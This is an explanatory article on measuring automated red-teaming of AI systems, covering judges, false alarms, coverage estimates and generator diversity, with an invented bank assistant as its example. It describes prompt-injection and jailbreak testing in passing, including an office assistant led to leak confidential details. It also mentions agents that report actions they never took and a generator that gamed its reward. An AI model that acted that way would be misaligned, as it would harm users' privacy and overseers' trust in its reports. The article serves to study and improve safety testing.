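# Coverage and irrelevant output in automated red-teaming and generated AI test cases

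## What automated red-teaming produces and when a result is irrelevant

In automated red-teaming, a program, usually a language model, writes test cases for an AI system, and a program also decides whether the system failed them. The name comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker against its own organisation. In AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team searches for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, and it can tailor its tests to the particular system. People do this slowly and at some expense, and programs are much faster. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report about 120 prompts sent, answered and scored per minute. Many of the results are not meaningful, so someone then has to work out which ones are.

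A bank might want to test the assistant on its website. It begins with a scope of five rules: quote only published fees, promise no refund that the fee policy rules out, reveal no customer's details to another, give no tax advice, and pass every formal complaint to a human. Testers supply some seeds, which are starting prompts such as an ordinary question about an overdraft fee. A generator (the model that writes the test cases) turns the seeds into many new prompts. The target, here the assistant, answers them. A judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a simple rule, marks each reply as a pass or a failure, and a log keeps the prompt, the reply and the verdict. A failure marked by the judge is a flagged result. It becomes a confirmed failure when a person has read it and agrees that the assistant broke one of the five rules.

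*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Microsoft Research, divides one round of an automated red-teaming run into seven steps. The system reads its past results, picks a risk and a strategy, and fetches a related seed if it has one. The generator writes a prompt and describes what safe behaviour would look like. The target responds, the judge records a verdict with its evidence and a severity, and the system saves everything for the next round.

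Judging a test result requires a source for what the correct behaviour is. Software testers call the rule that defines correct behaviour on a test case an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and confirming that this is right requires the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. When the question is whether an assistant gave tax advice, the standard might come from a written policy, a reviewer's opinion, or only what the judging model absorbed in training. The paper reviews 83 studies that used language models as oracles for ordinary software, and just over half of them reached verdicts without a specification.

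The judge approximates the oracle, often poorly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criterion one would ideally apply, such as an expert's reading of company policy, from the program that approximates it. When the target is an agent, which can use tools and change records, its own reply is weak evidence, because an agent can report an action it never took. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses oracles that inspect messages and stored records, and disregards the testing tool's own claim of success. In one case study, the tool Promptfoo used all ten permitted messages on a coding agent without obtaining the credential it was meant to extract. In the other, five messages were enough to make an office assistant post three confidential details to a group chat, and the records confirmed the leak. *GreyZone*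 logs broken runs separately, since a timeout does not show that the agent resisted an attack.

The most common measure automated red-teaming produces is the attack success rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the proportion of test inputs that produce a failed response. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the figure counts goals met, and that studies differ on what meeting a goal takes: some allow a single try, while others count the goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. If a prompt has a chance *p* of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a prompt with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B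 Chat, an older open model, to each of 160 unaltered prompts, using a setting that makes replies highly random. They found that 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once, whereas the study that published those prompts had reported 31% for a single try.

### Fixed, generated and adaptive tests

Many safety tests use stored prompts instead of a generator. A benchmark sends every system the same prompts, which makes it easy to compare systems and recheck earlier failures. But a developer can train against a known list, and Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Jailbreak-Zero* that a better score may then show memorisation. They prefer to give a generator a written policy that describes a whole class of violations and have it write the specific test cases.

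Some generators ignore the target's replies, while an adaptive generator uses each reply to choose the next prompt. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. A language model played 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with three chatbots, looking for moments when a chatbot overstepped, for example by promising that everything would certainly be fine. In one condition, the simulated patient followed a path written in advance; in the other, it pressed on whatever weakness the last reply had shown. The two conditions produced similar violation rates, but adaptation brought the first violation forward from an average of 9.21 turns to 4.64. One limitation is that a single model agent both judged the replies and planned the adaptive pressure, although the team checked the logs for 20 of the patients by hand.

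Fixed tests can overstate a defence's strength more seriously than that. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Several defences that let through few of the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The two rates are hard to compare directly, because the one for stored attacks covers 420 cases and the one for adaptive attacks covers only 40, drawn from a subset already known to be vulnerable.

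Zhang and colleagues warn that an unconstrained adaptive loop may produce repeated paraphrases or drift away from its seed, and these are two of the most common ways for a result to become useless.

### Six ways for a result to be irrelevant

A generated case can become invalid, meaning that it no longer tests what it was meant to test. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tool that deletes "not" from "I do not like the movie" but keeps "negative" as the expected label. When the software correctly answers "positive", the tool reports a bug. When people checked cases from four such tools, 44% were false alarms. In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023), changed meaning accounted for 55% of the false positives in reading-comprehension tests. In another 9%, the software gave a correct answer that was missing from the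 answer key. These tools edited sentences mechanically, so the percentages probably don't transfer to today's language-model generators, but any rewrite can change the correct answer while leaving the expected answer the same.

A test case can also be out of scope. If the bank's assistant provides a lasagne recipe, it has broken none of the five rules, however a general-purpose judge scores the answer. Srivastava and colleagues use a banking chatbot to argue that off-topic probes distort the attack success rate, and they propose scoring them separately. Published test sets also contain out-of-scope prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a well-known study and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and clearly be allowed in two.

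A result can also be irrelevant because it repeats an earlier one. For example, the assistant wrongly promises Anna a refund of her overdraft fee, and the generator then produces the same request under the name Ben. Hu and colleagues discard a successful prompt if its overlap with an earlier successful prompt, measured in pairs of adjacent words, is at least one third, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. Paraphrases that use different words pass this filter, so the researchers also group the successful prompts by topic.

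Some generated test cases are inputs that nobody would send. Huang and colleagues show a garbled restaurant-site review that opens "My gone to work this weekend to do an oil change". Realism, which some papers call fidelity, is how closely test cases resemble what the target meets in use. Hu and colleagues measure it with perplexity, which is higher when a language model rates a text as less probable. They tune a small model on real user prompts and divide the average perplexity of the real prompts by that of the generated ones, so a score of one half means that the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones on average. The score reflects how realistic the wording is but gives little indication of whether anyone would want what the prompt asks for.

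The judge can misread the reply. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged some replies as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text marker. Judges can also disagree on questions that a person could settle by counting. In one *AdversaBench* (2026) test, the testers had set the expected behaviour beforehand as "exactly 3 sentences". The target wrote several long paragraphs, yet one of three judging models passed it. Because the judges disagreed, the case went to a fourth model, which confirmed the failure.

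Finally, a failure may be real but unimportant, for example if the bank's style guide asks for answers of at most three sentences and the assistant writes four. Wei and colleagues had experts score every validated failure from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, with severity weighted double, and 21 of the 47 reached a combined score of 7 or more. Deciding which failures matter is still a judgement. *AdversaBench* tests whether models follow instructions, so the extra sentence would matter there.

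Whether a result is irrelevant usually depends on the purpose of the run. A string of gibberish that unlocks the assistant is a serious finding for a security tester, because an attacker can paste the same string. It is irrelevant to someone estimating how often ordinary customers get a wrong answer. Repeats of a known failure are likewise useless to a tester looking for new problems, but an engineer checking last month's repair needs them. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage for discovering risks, diversity (how much the cases differ from one another) for safety training, and realism for estimating violation rates in a live product. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming as an existence proof, where one good example is enough, from red-teaming as measurement, where the sampling and scoring have to be sound. Every purpose requires valid tests, because a correct reply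 to a botched test is not a failure.

### What coverage counts

In its simplest sense, coverage is the share of in-scope failure categories in which a run finds enough failures to meet a stated threshold. Hu and colleagues use 14 policy categories in eight languages, for 112 combinations, and count a combination as covered when more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts are both successful and unique. They note that a high score can mean a good red team or an unsafe target. A perfectly safe target would therefore score zero however thoroughly anyone tested it, so this kind of coverage needs to be reported with a separate measure of what the run tested.

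A tester who works from documentation can count claims instead. The bank's help pages might contain 60 checkable claims about the assistant, and the tester counts how many of them at least one valid case has checked. The pages then serve as the oracle, so the tester can check a disputed verdict against them.

Security researchers more often count attack types. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the fraction of techniques in its catalogue with at least one successful injection. This is useful because the attack success rate can fall while most vulnerabilities remain. Of the three defences *AutoPI* compares, the one that lowered the success rate the most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none reduced the number of techniques that worked. *SoK* (2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker builds them, and proposes counting the classes a run has tried, whether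 or not they succeeded. It presents this as an implication for design and has not shown that it makes testing faster.

One can also count distinct failures after merging repeats, but this count may rise while coverage of categories falls. Wei and colleagues ran their search on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with a requirement to spread across six threat categories, and found 47 vulnerabilities across all six. Without the requirement, they found 44, all in two categories. Their diversity score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, so the prompts were still varied despite being concentrated in fewer categories. The number of prompts is an even worse measure of failures, coverage or diversity, because ten thousand prompts can all be about the same overdraft fee.

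### One run of 1,000 cases

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 test cases against its assistant. The numbers are invented. A reviewer gives only one reason for discarding each result, although in practice there are often several.

| What happens | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The generator writes the cases | – | 1,000 |
| The case never arrives, or no reply comes back | 40 | 960 |
| The judge passes the reply | 840 | 120 |
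| The judge misread the reply | 24 | 96 |
| The case no longer tests the rule | 18 | 78 |
| The case lies outside the five rules | 13 | 65 |
| The failure repeats a known one | 45 | 20 |
| The failure is trivial | 6 | 14 |
| No customer would send the prompt | 5 | 9 |

The dashboard shows an attack success rate of 12.5%, or 120 flags out of 960 replies. Human reviewers confirm 65 of the flags as failures. That is a precision of 54%, a figure that depends heavily on how common real failures are. Merging duplicates leaves 20 distinct failures. A security team would work on 14 of them, and a team concerned only with everyday customers would work on nine. None of these figures estimates how often the assistant fails in use, because the generator was designed to provoke failures. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own results.

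The 840 passes also need review. Some of those cases were surely invalid or off-topic, and passing such a test is not evidence of safety. The judge will also have missed some real failures among them.

If the 14 failures fall under three of the five rules (refunds, fees and tax), coverage is 60%, with no failures found on customers' details or complaints. The log records 310 cases targeting customers' details and four targeting complaints. If the assistant failed 1% of valid cases of each type and the judge caught every failure, the chance of finding no failures would be about 4% with 310 independent cases and 96% with four.

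## Why false alarms outnumber rare failures

In the bank's run, reviewers confirmed about 7% of the replies as failures, and slightly more than half of the judge's flags were correct. Failures are often much rarer than 7%, especially after developers have fixed the obvious ones. A judge can then be right about most replies and still produce mainly false alarms, because there are so many acceptable replies that it could wrongly flag.

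Precision depends on three rates. The prevalence, *p*, is the share of attempts in which the target really fails. The judge's recall, *r*, is the share of those failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of sound replies that it flags by mistake. Correct flags therefore make up a share *pr* of all attempts, and false alarms make up a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

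precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a run has 10,000 attempts, the target fails in 1% of them, and the judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The judge flags 90 of the 100 real failures. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound replies, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 15% of the 585 flagged results are real failures. Reading them all at five minutes each takes about 49 hours, or about half an hour for each real failure found. The judge passes the other ten failures, so a reviewer who reads only the flagged results will miss them.

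False alarms outnumber detected failures whenever *p*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than *f*/*r*. For this judge, that happens when fewer than about one attempt in 19 is a real failure. Catching all 100 failures would raise the judge's precision to only 17%, while halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 27%.

If failures are rare enough, most of a judge's flags will be wrong even if it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 5% of sound replies. People tend to expect most of the flags to be right because they ignore prevalence, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from another field, where language models check whether citations are genuine. If 2% of citations are bad, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are fine. Two DeepSeek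 models catch at least 89% of the bad citations but have a precision below 3%, because they also flag so many good ones.

The same formula also gives the number of real failures per false alarm, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *r*/*f*. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, describes the judge and is 18 in the example. A judge with a higher likelihood ratio has better precision at any prevalence, so a benchmark can show which of two judges is better, though not what precision to expect in use. On a benchmark where half of the replies are failures, the example judge would have a precision of 95%, compared with 15% in the run of 10,000. The ranking holds only if the judges' error rates stay the same, and they may not when a generator starts producing more unusual cases.

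### What a broader search adds

The tester now broadens the search to more topics and question styles, and runs 20,000 attempts in total. The new areas contain fewer failures, so the number of failures rises only from 100 to 120. The judge flags 108 of them, 18 more than before. False alarms rise by 499, from 495 to 994. Reading the additional flags takes another 43 hours, and only 3.5% of them are real failures, so each additional failure found takes about 2.4 hours.

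This comparison assumes that all the failures are distinct, which is rarely true. A narrow search may keep finding the same few problems. Suppose the first 90 correct flags represent only 12 distinct failures, while the 18 additional ones include nine that nobody had seen. Each distinct failure then takes about 4.1 hours of reading in the original search and 4.8 hours in the added part. When every correct flag counted as a separate failure, the added part took more than four times as long per failure, but now it takes only slightly longer. The value of the broader search depends on how repetitive the narrow search was, which the tester can't tell from the number of flags.

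### Adding a second judge

A second judge can reread everything the first one flagged and pass on only what it also flags. Suppose it upholds 85% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms. In the run of 10,000, it removes about 445 of the 495 false alarms. Precision rises from 15% to 61%, and reading time falls from 49 hours to about ten and a half. But the second judge also rejects 13 or 14 of the 90 real failures the first one flagged, so the two together catch about 77 of the original 100.

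The failures the second judge misses are unlikely to be a random sample. An assistant that writes "I promise you a refund" is easy to catch, but one that writes "you should see that money back soon" may get past a judge that checks for an explicit promise. If the second judge consistently misses one kind of failure, that whole category can disappear from the results, and coverage falls by more than the loss of 15% of failures suggests. Someone has to read a sample of what the second judge rejected to notice this.

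Spending less effort on review can also leave more for a broader search. The table compares the invented runs, including one in which the second judge repeats the first judge's verdict on half of the flags.

| Run | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 attempts, one judge | 90 | 495 | 15% | 49 |
| 20,000 attempts, one judge | 108 | 994 | 10% | 92 |
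| 10,000 attempts, two independent judges | 77 | 50 | 61% | 11 |
| 20,000 attempts, two independent judges | 92 | 99 | 48% | 16 |
| 10,000 attempts, second judge repeats half the verdicts | 83 | 272 | 23% | 30 |

With two independent judges, the broader search finds slightly more real failures than the original search with one judge and requires a third as much reading. However, it takes 10,000 more attempts and about 1,100 calls to the second judge.

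Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, make a similar calculation for a cruder first judge. Their red-teaming tool had reported many successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to abandon its safety rules. When they read the replies, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the tool was matching. For such pattern-matching judges, they assume a recall of about 0.9, a false-positive rate of about 0.3 and a prevalence of 5%. Of 1,000 attempts, the judge flags 330, of which 45 are real, so precision is 0.14. Adding a second judge with the error rates used above raises precision to 0.57 and leaves about 67 results to read. Noumi and colleagues label these figures "Model predictions, not measurements", and their accuracy depends on the assumed rates.

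The calculation also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. In the last row of the table, the second judge copies the first on half of the flags, and more than half of the false alarms remain. If it always copied the first, it would remove none. Noumi and colleagues warn that two differently worded prompts to the same model come close to this. They recommend a second judge that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another provider or a rule-based check. For the bank, a program that checks whether the assistant actually issued a refund would be more useful than another model's opinion of the conversation.

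Some evidence suggests that models from different sources share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median verdict of three language models with the verdict of the most accurate single judge. In one condition the panel never beat that judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points, and in the other conditions no panel was clearly better. The comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers selected it on the same data. The study also tested panels that vote, not a second judge that only rereads flags, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a second judge would remove. Still, the result makes it risky to assume by default that different models make independent mistakes.

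### Results that the judge cannot score

Sometimes a judge can't reach a verdict because the call fails, the model's provider blocks the reply, or the target hedges and only partly complies. Noumi and colleagues report that many tools silently record these results as failed attacks, and confirmed this in their own evaluation of PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool.

Recording unscoreable results as passes lowers the judge's recall, so the run misses more failures. If *u*₁ is the share of real failures that the judge can't score and *u*₀ is the share of sound replies that it can't score, its recall falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *u*₁) and its false-positive rate falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *u*₀). Precision stays the same when the two shares are equal and falls when *u*₁ is larger.

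In the run of 10,000, suppose the judge can't score 30% of the real failures and 5% of the sound replies, and these unscored replies count as passes. The judge then flags 63 real failures instead of 90 and 470 sound replies instead of 495, so precision falls to 12%. The reported attack success rate drops from 5.9% to 5.3%, which makes the target look slightly safer even though the judge now misses 27 more real failures.

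Noumi and colleagues expect *u*₁ to be larger in practice, because an attack that is working is more likely to produce a reply that the provider blocks or cuts short. That is plausible for harmful requests but less obviously true for a bank's assistant, where a timeout may have nothing to do with what the customer asked.

To fix this, they put unscoreable results in a separate category, as *GreyZone* does with broken runs. A result goes there if the second judge abstains, if its verdict changes when they reword the scoring instructions, or if the budget runs out before it checks the result. In the example, the tester would report 533 flags, 525 unscoreable results and 8,942 passes. Readers could then see that the number of undetected failures might be much higher than the flags suggest.

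### How a mostly valid test set produces mostly invalid flags

Some false alarms come from invalid test cases rather than from judges. Invalid cases can make up most of the flagged results even when they are a small part of the test set.

Suppose the bank's generator rewrites a request for a forbidden refund so that the bank has charged the customer twice and owes the money. To pass the test, the assistant must still promise nothing. The judge will flag an assistant that correctly promises to return the money, so a good assistant will fail this test more reliably than a bad one.

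Let *q* be the share of cases that are invalid, *a* the rate at which the judge flags invalid cases, and *b* the rate at which it flags valid ones. The share of flagged results that come from invalid cases is then

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

If 100 of 1,000 test cases are invalid, and the judge flags 40% of those and 3% of the 900 valid cases, it flags 40 invalid cases and 27 valid ones. About 60% of the flagged cases are then invalid, even though only 10% of the test set is. When one case in ten is invalid, most flagged cases are invalid whenever the judge flags invalid cases more than nine times as often as valid ones.

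If a team checks a random sample of its generated cases and finds that 90% are valid, it still knows little about how many of the failures it reports are valid. It has to check those failures separately.

The share of flags that come from invalid cases rises as the target improves. If developers repair the assistant so that the judge flags only 1% of valid cases, the valid flags fall from 27 to nine, while the 40 invalid ones remain. Invalid cases then make up 82% of the flags, although neither the generator nor the judge has changed. An adaptive generator that treats every flag as a success can raise this share further, because it will learn to write more of whatever gets flagged, including invalid cases.

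### Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Once people have sorted the flags, the tester has a list of confirmed failures and must decide whether to keep searching. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new type. It is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of findings. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it in connection with their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

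This works because, if one finding is set aside at random, its type is missing from the rest only when that type was seen once. The share of findings whose types were seen only once is therefore a reasonable guess at how often another finding would be of a new type.

The bank had 65 confirmed failures of 20 distinct types. Suppose eight types occurred once, four occurred twice, and the other eight account for the remaining 49 failures. The estimated chance that the next confirmed failure is of a new type is 8/65, or about 12%. Dividing the eight types seen once by the 960 replies instead gives the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new type, which is about 0.8%, or one in 120. The related Chao1 estimator uses the numbers of types seen once and twice to estimate how many types the search has missed. Here it gives about 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 missing types, for a total of about 28.

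In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these estimates to software testing. He compared a tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still missing from the collection. He studied fuzzers, which generate huge numbers of inputs to make software misbehave, and a "species" could be any distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code. In one example, he ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance was below 1 in a million.

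The estimated share of reachable paths that the fuzzer had discovered rose from 78% at 12 hours to 98% at 24 hours, and Böhme suggests that 24 hours would be a sensible time to stop. A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have concluded that the fuzzer was closer to finished at 12 hours, when it had found nothing new for about 18 minutes, than at 24 hours, when it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier.

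A red-teaming run has far fewer findings than a fuzzer has inputs, so the estimate is much less certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee that, for *N* independent findings, the error is at most 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*N*) with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 64 percentage points for 65 findings, which makes an estimate of 12% useless, and about five points for 10,000 findings. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case bound, but a tester with a few dozen findings should still treat the estimate as rough.

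The estimate also depends on what counts as the same type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping text by wording leaves paraphrases separate, which increases the number of types seen once and makes the estimated chance of finding something new too high. If the bank treated Anna's refund and Ben's refund as different failures, its estimate would rise even though the assistant hadn't changed. Grouping too broadly makes the estimate too low. If all refund failures count as one type, a new way of extracting a refund won't count as new. Unreviewed false alarms also distort the estimate, because each unusual mistake by the judge can look like a new type.

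One test can also reveal several types at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented program in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch of code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by 100 tests gives a Good-Turing estimate of 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen in no other test, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was one fifth that of Good-Turing. The same problem could arise with an AI agent if one long session produces half a dozen failures that occur nowhere else.

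Even a good estimate covers only part of the risk. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), the guarantee extends only to problems that the testing tool can both reach and recognise. The estimate therefore leaves out failures in Polish if the bank's generator writes only in English, and failures involving tax advice if the judge can't recognise such advice. It also counts a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one.

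### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good-Turing estimation assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source. An adaptive generator violates this assumption by design, because it uses earlier results to choose the next test.

Suppose the bank's generator starts to focus on refunds, where the assistant is weak, and produces 200 more refund failures of a known type. Eight types have still been seen only once, but there are now 265 findings, so the estimate drops from 12% to 3%, even though the tester has learned nothing more about fees or complaints. If the generator then moves to complaints, new types may appear. A generator that discards every repeated failure before anyone counts them causes the opposite error, because each type then appears once and the estimate is 100%, however little remains to find.

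Böhme saw a sudden jump of this kind with libjpeg-turbo. After ten minutes, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, and he attributes the gap to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling. The results of that first study were still fairly encouraging for using the estimates with an adaptive tool, since most of his longer-range forecasts were accurate and the errors across six programs shrank as the runs went on.

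*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied fuzzers that use feedback from the program to guide their search. It found that the standard estimates of residual risk were systematically and substantially too low, because the chance of finding a particular error grows as the search learns. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to fall that far. The paper proposed new estimators for these fuzzers, but the correction may not carry over unchanged to a language model that invents prompts, since its search works quite differently.

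Statisticians can correct for uneven sampling if they know how uneven it is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains an unseen type of failure. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, it remains valid when testers check it after every session and stop once it is low enough. Testers can also change which tasks they sample as they go, provided they know how much more or less often each task appears in testing than in real use. A task tested twice as often as it occurs in use counts half as much. The ratio of a task's frequency in use to its frequency in testing also needs an upper limit, which testers can guarantee by always drawing a fixed share of tasks from ordinary use.

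A bank could meet these conditions by sampling from a log of real customer questions and including extra questions about complaints. It would struggle to meet them with generated prompts, because the bank wouldn't know how often customers would send them.

The method can also use an imperfect judge, as long as every real failure, including those the judge passes, has some chance of being reliably checked. Li and colleagues tested this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, using language-model labels in place of human verdicts. They needed 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10% when every session had a reliable label. With an imperfect judge and random checks, they needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. At five minutes a label, using the judge would cut the reading time from about 254 hours to 75, but it would require almost three times as many sessions.

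## How generators are made to look for different failures

A generator that learns from the judge's flags gains little by looking for a second kind of failure once it has found one that the judge often flags. Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly grants 60% of requests for a goodwill refund and gives tax advice in response to 40% of questions that fish for it. A generator trained only to collect flags does best by requesting a goodwill refund every time. Most remedies add a measure of how much the test cases differ to the generator's objective, but a generator can often raise that measure without finding a new kind of failure.

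### From sampling to reinforcement learning

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of getting a language model to write test cases. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test cases, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language judged the chatbot's replies.

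In zero-shot sampling, the researchers gave the generator the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million different questions. The generator's only objective was to write a plausible list, so the questions were varied and nearly all harmless. The chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) were flagged as offensive.

Few-shot sampling gives the generator earlier questions as examples. Perez and colleagues used five at a time, drawn at random with a weight of *e*^(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the judge's probability that the reply to that question was offensive. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.1. For supervised learning, they trained the generator on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, and stopped after one pass through the data to preserve variety.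 Both methods make near copies of earlier successful questions more likely.

Reinforcement learning trains the generator by trial and error to get a high score, called the reward. The reward here was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. It is 0.7 when *r* is 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. One reliable way of drawing offensive replies therefore scores higher per attempt than a range of questions whose replies get middling estimates. To keep the generator from settling on a single question, the researchers added a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's word choices have moved from those of the original model.

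| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot sampling | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
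| Questions written by paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how closely each question's wording matches the most similar question in a sample of the others, so a higher score means more repetition. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible tended to work. Most of the variety disappeared when the penalty weight dropped only from 0.4 to 0.35. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this by its common name, mode collapse.

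None of these figures measures the number of distinct failures. A 42% success rate that comes largely from one question is less useful than it seems to someone looking for new problems.

A measure of wording can also miss a change in what the test is about. When Perez and colleagues used a smaller generator and increasingly favoured the highest-scoring examples, offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, and the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. Self-BLEU, the diversity score, hardly changed. Offensive questions are still useful for studying abusive users, but they reveal much less about how the chatbot treats polite ones.

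To count as valid, a question only had to contain a question mark, which keeps out some broken text and little else. In a related test for bias, the generator also listed groups of people for the chatbot to discuss, including gnomes, people who like brunch, and "Jews and Gentiles", which covers everyone. Each of these would raise a count of different groups. Perez and colleagues recommend using the method only to suggest possible biases for people to review.

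### Rewards for novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried two remedies for collapse, a heavier penalty and more randomness. No penalty weight gave them prompts that were both varied and effective. Making the generator pick unlikely words more often helped somewhat, but a random generator can still keep returning to the same few successes because it isn't rewarded for trying new prompts.

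Their own method, curiosity-driven red-teaming, adds terms that do. The generator, written *π*, receives an instruction *z* and writes a prompt *x*, and the target replies with *y*. Training maximises the average of

*R*(*y*) − *β*·KL − *λ*₀ log *π*(*x*|*z*) + *λ*₁*B*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*B*₂(*x*)

*R*(*y*) is the judge's score for the reply, and *β*·KL is the same kind of penalty that Perez and colleagues used. The third term favours prompts that the generator was unlikely to write, which keeps its output somewhat random. The last two terms penalise repetition by comparing the prompt with every prompt the generator has written so far in training, and the *λ*s set how much each one counts. *B*₁ is the negative of the overlap in wording, measured by Self-BLEU and summed over word sequences of several lengths. *B*₂ is the negative of the sum of cosine similarities, which estimate how close two sentences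 are in meaning.

The calculation for the bank's assistant might look like this, using invented numbers. Both kinds of similarity run from 0 to 1, and the example omits the penalty and randomness terms.

| Prompt | Judge's score | Overlap in wording | Similarity in meaning | Total, weights of 1 | Total, weights of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's refund request again, under Ben's name | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.2 |
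| A complaint that the assistant fails to pass on | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| A harmless request for a lasagne recipe | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

With weights of 1, the complaint ranks first, as the tester would want, but the lasagne request already ranks above the repeated refund. With weights of 3, the lasagne request ranks above the complaint too, so the generator does best by asking for recipes. Hong and colleagues used weights of 1 throughout and warn that the right weights may depend on the model and the task.

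The researchers reported diversity only among prompts whose replies exceeded a toxicity threshold, so variety among harmless prompts couldn't raise the figures. By that measure, their generator's prompts were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. The two methods were about equally effective when the target model continued a piece of text, but theirs was more effective against two models trained to follow instructions.

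For the instruction-following tests, the researchers also subtracted a detector's estimate of the probability that the prompt was gibberish. This removed most of the nonsense. However, one target, Dolly-v2-7B, tended to continue unfinished text instead of answering it, and the generator sometimes exploited this by sending unfinished sentences. These aren't gibberish, but a tester learns little from them about how Dolly answers real questions.

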